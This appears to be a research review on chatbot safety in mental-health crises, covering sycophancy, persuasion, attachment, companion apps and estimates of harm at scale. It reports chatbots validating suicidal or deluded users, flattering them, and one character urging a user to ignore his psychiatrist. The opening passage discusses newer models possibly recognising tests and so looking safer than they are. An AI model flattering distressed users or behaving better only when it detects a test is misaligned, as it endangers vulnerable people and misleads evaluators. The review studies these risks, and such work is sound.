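A direct experiment would use two versions of each conversation. One would keep the signs of a test, such as an implausibly tidy story, and the other would replace them with the typing errors and changes of subject found in real chats. The user would be in equal danger in both. If newer models failed more often in the realistic version and older models didn't, the newer models' ability to recognize tests would be inflating their apparent progress. Researchers could also tell the model that it was being tested and see how much its replies improved.

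### What would separate the two views

The two views predict different results in several comparisons between older and newer models:

| Comparison | If approval-seeking is becoming rarer | If it is becoming harder to see |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that clinicians find but automated judges miss | No more common in newer models | A growing share of all failures |
| Subtle validation, graded without knowing the model | Falls along with open endorsement | Stays level or rises as open endorsement falls |
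| Users who want validation and users who don't | Failure rates fall for both | Failure rates fall mainly for those who don't |
| Users' immediate ratings and their condition weeks later | Agree at least as well as before | Drift apart |
| More training on approval, with the same penalties | Harmful validation doesn't increase | Harmful validation increases while test scores hold steady |
| Realistic and obviously artificial tests | Similar results | Newer models do better only on the artificial ones |

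Clinicians could make the first comparison now, because Transluce has published its transcripts and scores. They would read a random sample of conversations that the automated judges had passed, half from GPT-4o and half from recent models, without knowing which model produced each one. The sample should include many conversations with users who were seeking agreement, since a model that has learned to please only susceptible people would look safe with everyone else.

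## Do more persuasive and personal systems deepen attachment?

In randomised trials, chatbots that act like friends deepen attachment modestly, and they don't have to be more capable to do it. Newer chatbots also seem to be more persuasive. It is much less certain that either change makes a crisis worse, because these trials studied general samples of adults, not people in crisis.

Persuasion, attachment and harm need separate evidence because each can occur without the others. People grow attached to pets, which can't make arguments, and a user attached to a chatbot may follow its good advice as well as its bad advice.

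### Persuading strangers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

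| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

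These experiments compare AI with people, so they are only indirect evidence that newer models persuade better than older ones. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a 2023 review found AI no more persuasive than people on average. Models have therefore probably become more persuasive, although the earlier studies used different tasks. The new experiments used several models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and their main results don't isolate the effects of size, post-training or personalisation.

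Much of the AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was making false claims.

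This skill may have little to do with validating someone in distress. The researchers instructed the AI to change strangers' minds by giving them information. A chatbot that agrees with a suicidal man that his family would be better off without him doesn't need to change his mind or give him facts. Rapport also didn't seem to make people much more persuasive. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, their partner's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who said they relied on facts.

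Delusions are the most likely exception, because a deluded user may well ask for evidence. GPT-5 helped Lee, a fictional user, keep a log of proof that he lived in a simulation. A model that can produce dozens of plausible claims in 15 minutes could make such a belief far more elaborate.

But a chatbot could use the same skill to persuade a user to seek help. Hackenburg and colleagues cite one set of experiments in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and another in which it persuaded them to give such beliefs up. In the donation experiment, the AI's biggest lead in participants' ratings was on "implementation intentions", which are plans for when and how to act. A chatbot with that skill might get a suicidal user to decide whom to call tonight. The evidence for this skill is weak, though, because participants rated the AI higher on everything, perhaps only because it had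 convinced them.

The AI's average effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. People in crisis may return to a chatbot every day for weeks, but the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations on one subject accumulate.

### Making a chatbot friendlier without making it smarter

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a chatbot's manner while leaving its abilities largely alone. They used a steering vector, a pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to push it towards a trait:

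steered activity = original activity + λ × relationship-seeking pattern

At λ = +1, Llama-3.1-70B joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and expressed interest in the user's life, while at λ = −1 it was cold and formal. Changing λ barely affected how coherent its answers were.

The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ and had them talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

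| Outcome | Effect of relationship-seeking |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 points |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort in disclosing personal information | +2.5 |

These effects are fairly small, but they came from less than four hours of conversation in total. They also followed a different course from enjoyment. Participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the others in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Meanwhile, sadness at the end of conversations grew in every group, mostly in the last week, so some of the increase may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending.

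About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependency. Chance alone could produce that percentage, because if the two ratings changed randomly and independently, about a quarter of people would show this pattern. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was one more person for every 11 when the conversations were also about emotional subjects instead of politics.

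Attachment increased with warmth only up to about λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, where the chatbot may have seemed excessive or fake. Kirk and colleagues also had an automated judge score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking, which rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at λ = 0.28, so models were moving towards the level that produced the most attachment. The analysis ends in 2025, just as OpenAI began training its models to discourage emotional reliance, so the rise may not have continued.

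Memory had much less effect than a relationship-seeking style. Some participants talked to a version that could draw on their earlier conversations, but this made little difference to most outcomes. Users found the relationship-seeking versions more personalised than the relationship-avoiding ones, even without memory. Other tests have found that memory can make a model more sycophantic, but it wasn't what made people attached in this trial.

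### Does heavy use cause dependence?

In the other large trial, neither the use of text or voice nor the type of conversation significantly affected loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial, in which a team that included researchers from OpenAI and MIT followed 981 people for four weeks. The team randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

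This null result contradicts Kirk and colleagues less than it may seem to, because Fang and colleagues had half as many participants and changed the voice and the topic, while Kirk and colleagues directly changed how much the model behaved like a friend. But it suggests that an expressive voice alone isn't enough to deepen attachment. It also replaces some findings that are still in circulation. OpenAI said in its summary of the first results that non-personal conversations tended to increase emotional dependence, especially with heavy use, but the later version of the paper reports no significant effect of topic.

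Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Every group used a chatbot, so the trial also can't show whether participants would have been better off without one.

An exploratory result from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) points the other way. Over a week, participants who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a slightly larger drop in loneliness (p = 0.046). This evidence is weak too, because these participants also chose how much to write. Both results could be right if a chatbot relieves loneliness after each conversation but doesn't make the user less lonely in the long run. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood just after a conversation, but four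 weeks of use had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

### Agreement that brings users back

Sycophancy could also build attachment by making a chatbot more pleasant to consult than a friend who disagrees. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a conflict, then read an AI's reply. In the other, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Both experiments randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or non-sycophantic AI.

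| Effect of the sycophantic AI | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again. This is a step towards dependence, but the experiments didn't measure dependence, despite the paper's title. Each participant had one short encounter and said how willing they were to return, but the experiments didn't track whether they did.

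The drop in willingness to repair relationships may be the more important result for crises. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has fallen out with her sister, and it assures her that she did nothing wrong. If she becomes suicidal a month later, she may have one fewer person to call. The chatbot's reply wouldn't look like a crisis failure, because she wasn't in danger at the time. This is an inference, since Cheng and colleagues deliberately used low-stakes conflicts and didn't track what happened to the relationships.

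### What warmth does to accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, found that warmth can lead more directly to bad replies. They took 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations, rewrote them to be warmer without changing their content, and trained five models on the rewritten replies. They asked the original and warmer models the same questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

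The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average, which is below the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Roughly speaking, a crisis chatbot has to handle users who are sad and believe something false.

Training two of the models on cold replies instead didn't have this effect, so the cause was probably the warmth and not the extra training. The pattern held for models of every size tested, from 8 billion parameters up to GPT-4o, which suggests that greater capability doesn't prevent the problem. The usual tests wouldn't have revealed it, because the warm models did about as well as the originals on general knowledge and mathematics, with one exception, and refused openly harmful requests about as often.

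But the questions had factual answers, and nobody was in danger. The researchers also trained only for warmth, whereas a developer can train for crisis handling too. Claude Opus 4.5 was warm towards Lee and still among the safest models in that test. So warmth seems to carry a risk that other training can offset.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, thousands of users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. According to Keeman and Keeman, users called GPT-4o "warm" and "the only one that actually listened", and its successors "cold" and "soulless". The successors were more capable by most measures, so these users were attached to how GPT-4o responded to them rather than to its capability.

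The users who protested may not have been missing empathy, since an automated judge found the models equally empathetic. They may plausibly have missed being agreed with. GPT-4o behaved much worse than GPT-5 in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, partly by flattering users, and a user used to enthusiastic agreement might well find ordinary disagreement cold. Familiarity could also explain the protests. Keeman and Keeman describe similar grief among users of the companion app Replika after an update abruptly changed its behaviour.

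The protests can't show how common such attachment was, because contented users had no reason to post. They also don't show that attachment harmed anyone. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that would be 800,000 people if the share applied to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in October 2025. Some users described GPT-4o as their main emotional support, and the danger to them may have come from its withdrawal.

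### From attachment to crisis

Whether attachment makes a crisis worse depends partly on what the chatbot tells people to do. Suppose a chatbot steers 90 of 100 users in crisis towards help and encourages the other 10 in something harmful. If 30% of the users in each group act on its replies, 27 seek help and 3 come to harm. If attachment raises that share to 40%, nine more seek help and one more comes to harm. If the chatbot failed half the time, attachment would add as many harmed users as helped ones.

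This calculation leaves out the people a user might otherwise have told. If attachment also led ten of the 100 to stop confiding in a friend who would have got them help, the nine-person gain would disappear. Sophie Rottenberg's mother believes something like this happened to her daughter, although ChatGPT had recommended a crisis line. Lower failure rates would not prevent this harm, because it can happen even when the chatbot replies well.

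None of the trials above measured this displacement in people at risk, and a trial that deliberately deepened their attachment would be unethical. Researchers could instead try to reduce attachment. They could recruit people who already confide in a chatbot every day, randomly give half of them a version that is equally kind but less like a friend, and track how often each group talks to relatives, friends or a therapist. Even this approach calls for caution, because Kirk and colleagues found that 15.8% of participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version of their chatbot felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5% for the other versions.

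## Do the gains reach companion apps and products built on open or older models?

The gains often don't reach these products. A safety gain reaches another company's app only if that company adopts the improved model and doesn't undo the gain with its own prompt or training. In tests from mid-2026, two popular companion apps showed about three times as many harmful behaviours per conversation as four general assistants, and at least seven times as many as the two safest assistants.

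### Where a safety gain can stop

When a laboratory retrains its model to recognise suicidal users more reliably, people who use the laboratory's own app get the new model as soon as the laboratory switches them over. Another company that uses the model through the API benefits only when it moves to the new version. It may delay because a new model can change the personality of a character its customers love. Older models can also remain available to other companies, as GPT-4o did after OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT.

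Even a company that promptly updates to a newer model gets only part of the protection. Saltz and Leibowicz distinguish the model from the product around it and from the policies that govern its use. ChatGPT's routing and safety summaries are part of the product, so another company has to build its own.

The second company usually also writes a persona into a prompt that the user may never see, such as a devoted girlfriend who never steps out of character. If a user tells her that he wants to die, the instruction to stay in character conflicts with the model's training, which makes it more likely to ask about suicide and suggest help.

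Further training can weaken the original safeguards more permanently. A developer might train a model on thousands of dark or erotic stories so that it refuses less often in role-play. The model may then also refuse less often in a real crisis. Even training that seems harmless can have side effects. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher found that training models to sound warmer made them more likely to accept false beliefs.

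Open-weight models pose a further problem because nobody can recall them. The original developer can publish a safer version, but people who downloaded the old one can keep running it or build new products on it. Meta offers developers Llama Guard, a separate model that flags content about suicide and self-harm, but Saltz and Leibowicz note that developers can choose whether to enable such protections.

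### What the apps run on

Companion apps disclose too little for outsiders to tell which of these obstacles matters most. Character.AI's default model was called PipSqueak in January 2026 and PipSqueak 2 by the middle of the year, but the names don't reveal what the company built them from. Google licensed Character.AI's language model in August 2024 in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026, *No license required*). That licence lets Google use Character.AI's technology, so it isn't evidence that improvements to Gemini reach Character.AI's users.

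In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested Character.AI and Replika but could name a model version only for Character.AI. They warn that companion apps change their models without public version numbers. If Replika's replies became safer, outsiders couldn't tell whether the company had changed the model, the prompt or a filter.

### Four models in simulated crises

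Researchers can still test models that developers are known to use for companion apps. One is Euryale, a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 that a member of the open-model community trained further. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) compared it with two other open-weight models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and with GPT-5.

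The MIT team began with 18 reported cases of serious harm involving chatbots, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 adapted every case to 24 combinations of age, sex and income, with five versions of each, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the user's messages, which became more alarming in stages based on clinical models of each condition. All four models received the same messages. GPT-5-mini then judged whether each reply made harm more likely, less likely or neither.

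The study nominally covers 147,120 responses, four to each of 36,780 crisis messages. The team excluded some conversations because of technical errors, and its results by category add up to 139,808 responses. Of these, 53% improved the user's situation and 37% made it worse.

Averaged over the six crisis types, GPT-5 improved the situation in 86.7% of its replies, compared with 57.2% for Gemma, 43.8% for Llama and 25.8% for Euryale. The team also grouped similar scenarios, and the table shows the percentage of replies that made things worse in the largest reported group for each crisis type.

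| Crisis type | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 4 Maverick | Euryale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 1.9 | 28.3 | 27.8 | 30.8 |
| Suicide | 7.6 | 32.9 | 28.1 | 57.0 |
| Anorexia | 9.9 | 18.6 | 26.7 | 54.6 |
| Psychosis | 14.5 | 53.2 | 41.5 | 67.9 |
| Addiction | 15.4 | 45.7 | 33.4 | 69.6 |
| Homicide | 29.5 | 73.1 | 48.6 | 82.2 |

Gemma made things worse more often than Llama in five of the six groups, but it also helped more often overall. Llama sometimes replied only that it couldn't help, which the judge counted as neutral in some cases and harmful in others. Gemma's failures sometimes had a more encouraging tone. When a simulated user close to suicide described setting bills to pay automatically and labelling a folder of documents for a niece, Gemma called this practical and praised the user's bravery in sharing it.

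Most of the models did better as the danger became more obvious. GPT-5's share of helpful replies rose from 76.4% in the first stage to 93.0% in the fourth, while Euryale's stayed at about 26%.

The study may overstate GPT-5's performance, because GPT-5 wrote the users' messages and a smaller GPT-5 model scored the replies. But this can't easily explain the differences among the other three models. The scoring model's input also included a description of each scenario and its expected harm, but not the earlier conversation. Including the expected harm could have made the scoring stricter for every model.

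The team didn't test the Llama 3.3 model underneath Euryale, so the results don't prove that role-play training made Euryale dangerous. Running both models on the same scenarios would show how much of Meta's safety training survived. The team also used no system prompts, the standing instructions that an app gives its model. An app built on Euryale could be safer than the model was in these tests if it adds good instructions, or more dangerous if it adds a reckless persona.

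### An open model that withdrew

An app can also inherit a less obvious failure from its underlying model. OLMo-2-32b is a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, about as capable as GPT-4o mini on academic tests. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, 43 therapists and trainees played fictional clients who each sent the model seven messages. Each message revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or a past suicide attempt. The participants then labelled the model's 829 replies.

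OLMo nearly always expressed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support, but it named a specific service in only 41% of replies and invited the client to keep talking in 14%. The researchers estimate that it was 16% as likely to make that invitation after seven messages as after the first. Over the same period, it became more likely to acknowledge the risk.

Each message added a risk factor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of growing risk from that of a longer conversation. It also covers one model and only five of the 5,040 possible orders of the seven risk factors.

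Experts disagree about whether fewer invitations to keep talking are a failure. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) argues that chatbots should quickly pass troubled teenagers to a person instead of prolonging the conversation. The clinicians who tested OLMo worry more that users will feel dismissed. A chatbot could address both concerns by talking with the user until a person takes over. OLMo's developers could train a later version to do this, but apps that kept using the tested version wouldn't change.

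### Companion apps against general assistants

Liao and colleagues, from Singapore's media regulator and the research group FAR.AI, tested chatbots through the public interfaces that people use. They simulated six people of different ages, each in two versions, one thinking about suicide and the other planning it. These simulated users held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. On Character.AI, they talked to a best friend, a therapist and a "bully cheerleader", three characters running on the same model. An automated judge, GPT-5.4, counted nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as glorifying suicide, validating harmful beliefs or drawing the user away from other people.

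| System | Harmful behaviours per conversation | Conversations with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI characters and Replika | 12.0–17.4 | 58–95% |
| Grok 4.3 | 12.0 | 65–100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 4.5 | 28–43% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 10–23% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.4 | 10–23% |

(Gemini's average is inferred from the general assistants' joint average of 5.0. The percentage ranges include separate results for users who were thinking about suicide and users who were planning it.)

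The bully alone can't explain Character.AI's poor result, because even the best-scoring companion averaged 12 harmful behaviours per conversation. The model or the rest of the product must have contributed. When users moved from thinking about suicide to planning it, the companion apps became more likely to glorify suicide, help users towards it or supply dangerous information.

Grok, a recent general assistant from a large developer, did as badly as some of the companions. The gains haven't reached every leading laboratory or every app. Transluce also found weaker results among the Chinese developers it tested. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 showed at least one harmful behaviour in nearly half of their conversations, though Liao and colleagues describe these as isolated misjudgements.

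The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, which is a weaker check than having them score the conversations. The simulated conversations were also set in Singapore and included some Singlish and other local languages, which some products may have handled less well than others.

Companion chatbots also did worse than general assistants in an earlier study by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (2025), which simulated teenagers' health crises with 15 companions and 10 assistants. All the assistants had a content policy on self-harm, but only seven of the companions did. The companions' replies were worse on all five measures, including empathy, according to Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight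 risks*. One companion told a simulated teenager with suicidal thoughts to act on them. With only three conversations per chatbot, the study is better evidence about the two groups than about any single product.

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) looked more closely at Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They set it to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend and had nine simulated users get to know it before raising any difficult subject. An automated classifier judged 15.2% of Replika's 1,674 replies harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when simulated users with eating disorders described compensating for what they had eaten, though that figure is based on only about 30 replies.

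The emotions Replika's replies express may help explain these failures. Most replies expressed curiosity (39.8%) or caring (20.7%), and almost none expressed disapproval. Curiosity keeps a conversation going, but a user who describes starving herself may need the chatbot to object.

### "Therapists" on Character.AI

Hengesbach and Winters, of the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested five of Character.AI's most popular therapist and psychiatrist characters, each with more than a million recorded interactions. A researcher played an adult with anxiety and depression who disliked his antidepressant, and exchanged roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character. Character.AI's rules forbid characters that give medical advice, but such characters were easy to find.

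Two of the characters first urged the user to consult a psychiatrist but later helped him plan how to stop taking the drug. One gave its plan about 100 messages into the conversation. When the user then said his psychiatrist thought the medication was good for him, the character told him to "Forget the professional advice for a moment." A test that stopped after 20 turns would probably have missed this.

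The tests involved one researcher, one conversation per character and no general assistant for comparison, so they can't show how common such advice is. The user wasn't in an acute crisis, but stopping an antidepressant without supervision can bring depression back, and someone with a history of suicidal thoughts might receive the same encouragement to stop.

The product's design added to the problem. A warning that the character was not a licensed professional disappeared once the conversation began, but a smaller notice that the character was AI remained. Character.AI also sent emails announcing new messages from the character, which could draw a user back into a conversation that was going badly.

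### Age limits and legal duties

On 25 November 2025, after several families had sued, Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 it agreed to settle five such lawsuits, including one over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida. The age limit may prevent many dangerous conversations with teenagers, but it doesn't protect adults, and it depends on the company knowing which users are under 18. Only nine of the 25 chatbots in Brewster's study had any procedure for checking users' ages.

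California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. They must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. When they know a user is a minor, they must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. Illinois has prohibited AI systems from providing therapy.

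California's legal duties apply to an app's operator whichever model the app uses, so they can cover products that never receive a laboratory's model updates. But they don't set a maximum failure rate. The law also offers little protection to people who run a downloaded model on their own computers, because no company is operating the chatbot for them.

### When open models and specialised apps do well

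Open weights alone don't make a model unsafe. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored almost as well as GPT-5-nano when Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested models on single messages. Even Gemma, which responded poorly to psychosis in the MIT simulation, improved the situation in 81% of its replies about anorexia.

An app can also improve a weak model's replies without retraining it. A companion app could add instructions to its prompt, similar to the protocol that made replies safer in the study by Goel and colleagues, and filter out dangerous replies. Nobody has shown that the protocol would still work with a romantic persona over hundreds of messages, but this would be easy to test.

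Specialised products may do better than companions. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, simulated teenagers put six harmful proposals to each of ten chatbots. The two companions endorsed seven of the 12 proposals they received, while the eight chatbots acting as therapists endorsed 12 of 48. The sample is small, and the Character.AI tests show that calling a character a therapist is no safeguard. Ash, the mental health chatbot, also did better than OpenAI's models, though partly because it said less.

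## Can total harm grow while the failure rate falls?

A chatbot that fails less often can still do more harm overall if enough extra people in crisis use it, or if they use it more. It is unclear whether this has happened with ChatGPT, because OpenAI has published estimates of how many people use it and roughly what share are in crisis, but not of how often those people talk to it about their crisis or how its failures affect them.

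Total harm is the product of five factors:

total harm = users × share in crisis × crisis conversations per user × failure rate × harm per failure

| Factor | Meaning | Figure for ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Users | People who use the chatbot in a given week | 1.2 billion in September 2026 |
| Share in crisis | The proportion of them who are suicidal, self-harming, psychotic or manic | Rough estimates from October 2025 |
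| Crisis conversations per user | The average number that each user in crisis has in that week | No direct figure |
| Failure rate | The share of those conversations that contain a crisis failure | Mostly relative changes |
| Harm per failure | The average damage a failure does | No figure |

The formula is true by definition, because each factor's denominator cancels an earlier term, leaving only the harm. It becomes an approximation when a factor comes from a different source, such as a failure rate from a test of deliberately hard cases.

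### How many users are in crisis?

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that came to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people, respectively. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

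OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed definitions of such conversations, having outside clinicians review them, and using a detection system to look for matches in real traffic. It called the results an initial analysis and warned that they could change materially as its definitions and methods improved. The 0.15% may be too high because of false alarms, or too low because it leaves out people who only hint at suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues also point out that nobody outside OpenAI has validated the numbers, and that they don't separate psychosis in general from delusions that involve AI.

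Converting a weekly figure into a yearly one requires knowing how many people are counted in more than one week. With 1.2 million people in danger each week, the yearly total could range from 1.2 million, if they are the same people every week, to about 62 million, if they are different people each week.

KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said up to 1,500 people a week may talk about suicide on ChatGPT. OpenAI's own estimate is 800 times higher, so the two figures can't refer to the same group.

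OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the reported user count to more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of the share of users in crisis. Applying the earlier percentages to 1.2 billion users gives 1.8 million people with signs of suicidal planning or intent and 840,000 with signs of psychosis or mania.

The share may have changed, however, because the mix of users has changed. ChatGPT's growth broadened across age groups and countries in early 2026, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026). If the 400 million additional users were half as likely to be suicidal as the first 800 million, the total would be 1.5 million instead of 1.8 million.

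OpenAI also found signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users but 0.01% of messages. If those users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages showed such signs, or one in fourteen if they sent twice as many. Repeating this calculation every year, with the number of messages included, would show whether people in crisis were using ChatGPT more heavily.

### From 800 million users to 1.2 billion

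The 1.2 billion figure appears to cover ChatGPT alone. Altman told OpenAI's DevDay conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026). OpenAI also reported more than 1.2 billion ChatGPT users in December, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) is less specific, referring to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which could include other products. The distinction matters because OpenAI's executives had earlier counted a billion users across all the products that run on its models. ChatGPT itself reached a billion only in August 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *ChatGPT Tops 1B Weekly Users As OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.6*.

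Users therefore grew by half in about a year. If the failure rate fell by 65%, as OpenAI estimated for its October 2025 update, and nothing else changed, total harm fell to about half its former level:

(1.2 billion ÷ 800 million) × (1 − 0.65) = 0.525

If crisis use per user also doubled, the total would be 1.05 times its former level, which is slightly more harm than before. The answer depends heavily on which estimate of the improvement is right:

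| Fall in the failure rate | Total harm if only users grow by half | Total harm if crisis use per user also doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (clinicians' ratings on psychosis and mania) | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| 52% (clinicians' ratings on suicide and self-harm) | 0.72 | 1.44 |
| 65% (OpenAI's estimate for real traffic) | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| About 93% (simulated self-harm conversations) | 0.11 | 0.21 |

The last row uses figures from Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which reports that OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in roughly 99% of replies, compared with 86% for an earlier model. Only the 65% is an estimate for ordinary use, and the baseline for the clinicians' ratings is GPT-4o, not the first GPT-5.

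The 65% fall happened in October 2025, before the growth to 1.2 billion users. Since just after that update, total harm has risen by half unless later models reduced the failure rate further or one of the other factors fell. OpenAI's later scores moved in both directions, so a further fall in the failure rate is plausible but not certain.

User growth may also have offset the improvement from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5. ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, when GPT-4o was its main model, and 800 million in October. If the clinicians' ratings applied to real conversations, total harm in October would have been between 4% lower and 22% higher than in February.

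Use per user could have risen or fallen since then. In August 2026 OpenAI lifted the message limits on text conversations for free accounts, so someone in distress can now keep talking for longer. But The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. These figures come from OpenAI and cover all teenage users, and a teenager in crisis may be among the 2%.

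### How many people confide in chatbots?

Surveys find that a large minority of young people ask chatbots for emotional support. The research institute RAND surveyed about 1,000 teenagers and young adults across the United States. In RAND's *Youth Are Using Chatbots as Therapists. What Are the Risks?* (2026), Ryan McBain says that 13% had sought advice from a chatbot when they felt sad, angry or nervous, rising to 22% of those aged 18 to 21. About two thirds of these users did so at least monthly. A poll by the health research group KFF found that about three in ten adults under 30 had asked a chatbot for mental or emotional health advice in the past year.

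NPR cites a 2026 study in *JAMA Pediatrics* that puts the figure at up to one in five teenagers and young adults. This is higher than RAND's 13%, but the difference may not reflect growth, because the two studies may differ in their questions and age groups. To measure growth, researchers would need to ask comparable samples the same question every year.

Wider use for emotional support doesn't necessarily mean more crisis conversations, since most of these users want help with ordinary problems like a breakup or poor sleep. Tom Insel, a former head of the US National Institute of Mental Health, told KFF Health News that OpenAI engineers had estimated that 5 to 10% of users rely on ChatGPT for mental health support. With 800 million users, that is 40 to 80 million people, 33 to 67 times as many as show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

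These surveys may also miss most people who develop delusions. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, collects accounts from people harmed in this way. Its founder, Etienne Brisson, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy. Many people start with practical tasks and later raise personal subjects, so growth in everyday use could matter as much as growth in use for emotional support.

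### Lawsuits and deaths by model

Most of the lawsuits that name a model concern GPT-4o. Digital Trends, citing an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report, counts at least 13 of these. The same report links long ChatGPT conversations in 2025 to at least seven suicides, one murder-suicide and one mass shooting, some of which involved other models. It doesn't establish that ChatGPT caused any of them.

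Plaintiffs are still filing new cases. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide (The Straits Times, *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide*, 2026). A California court has grouped many of the cases in one proceeding, and on 16 October the campaigning law firm Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more that it expects to join them. Two of the plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who are both recovering, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them psychotic.

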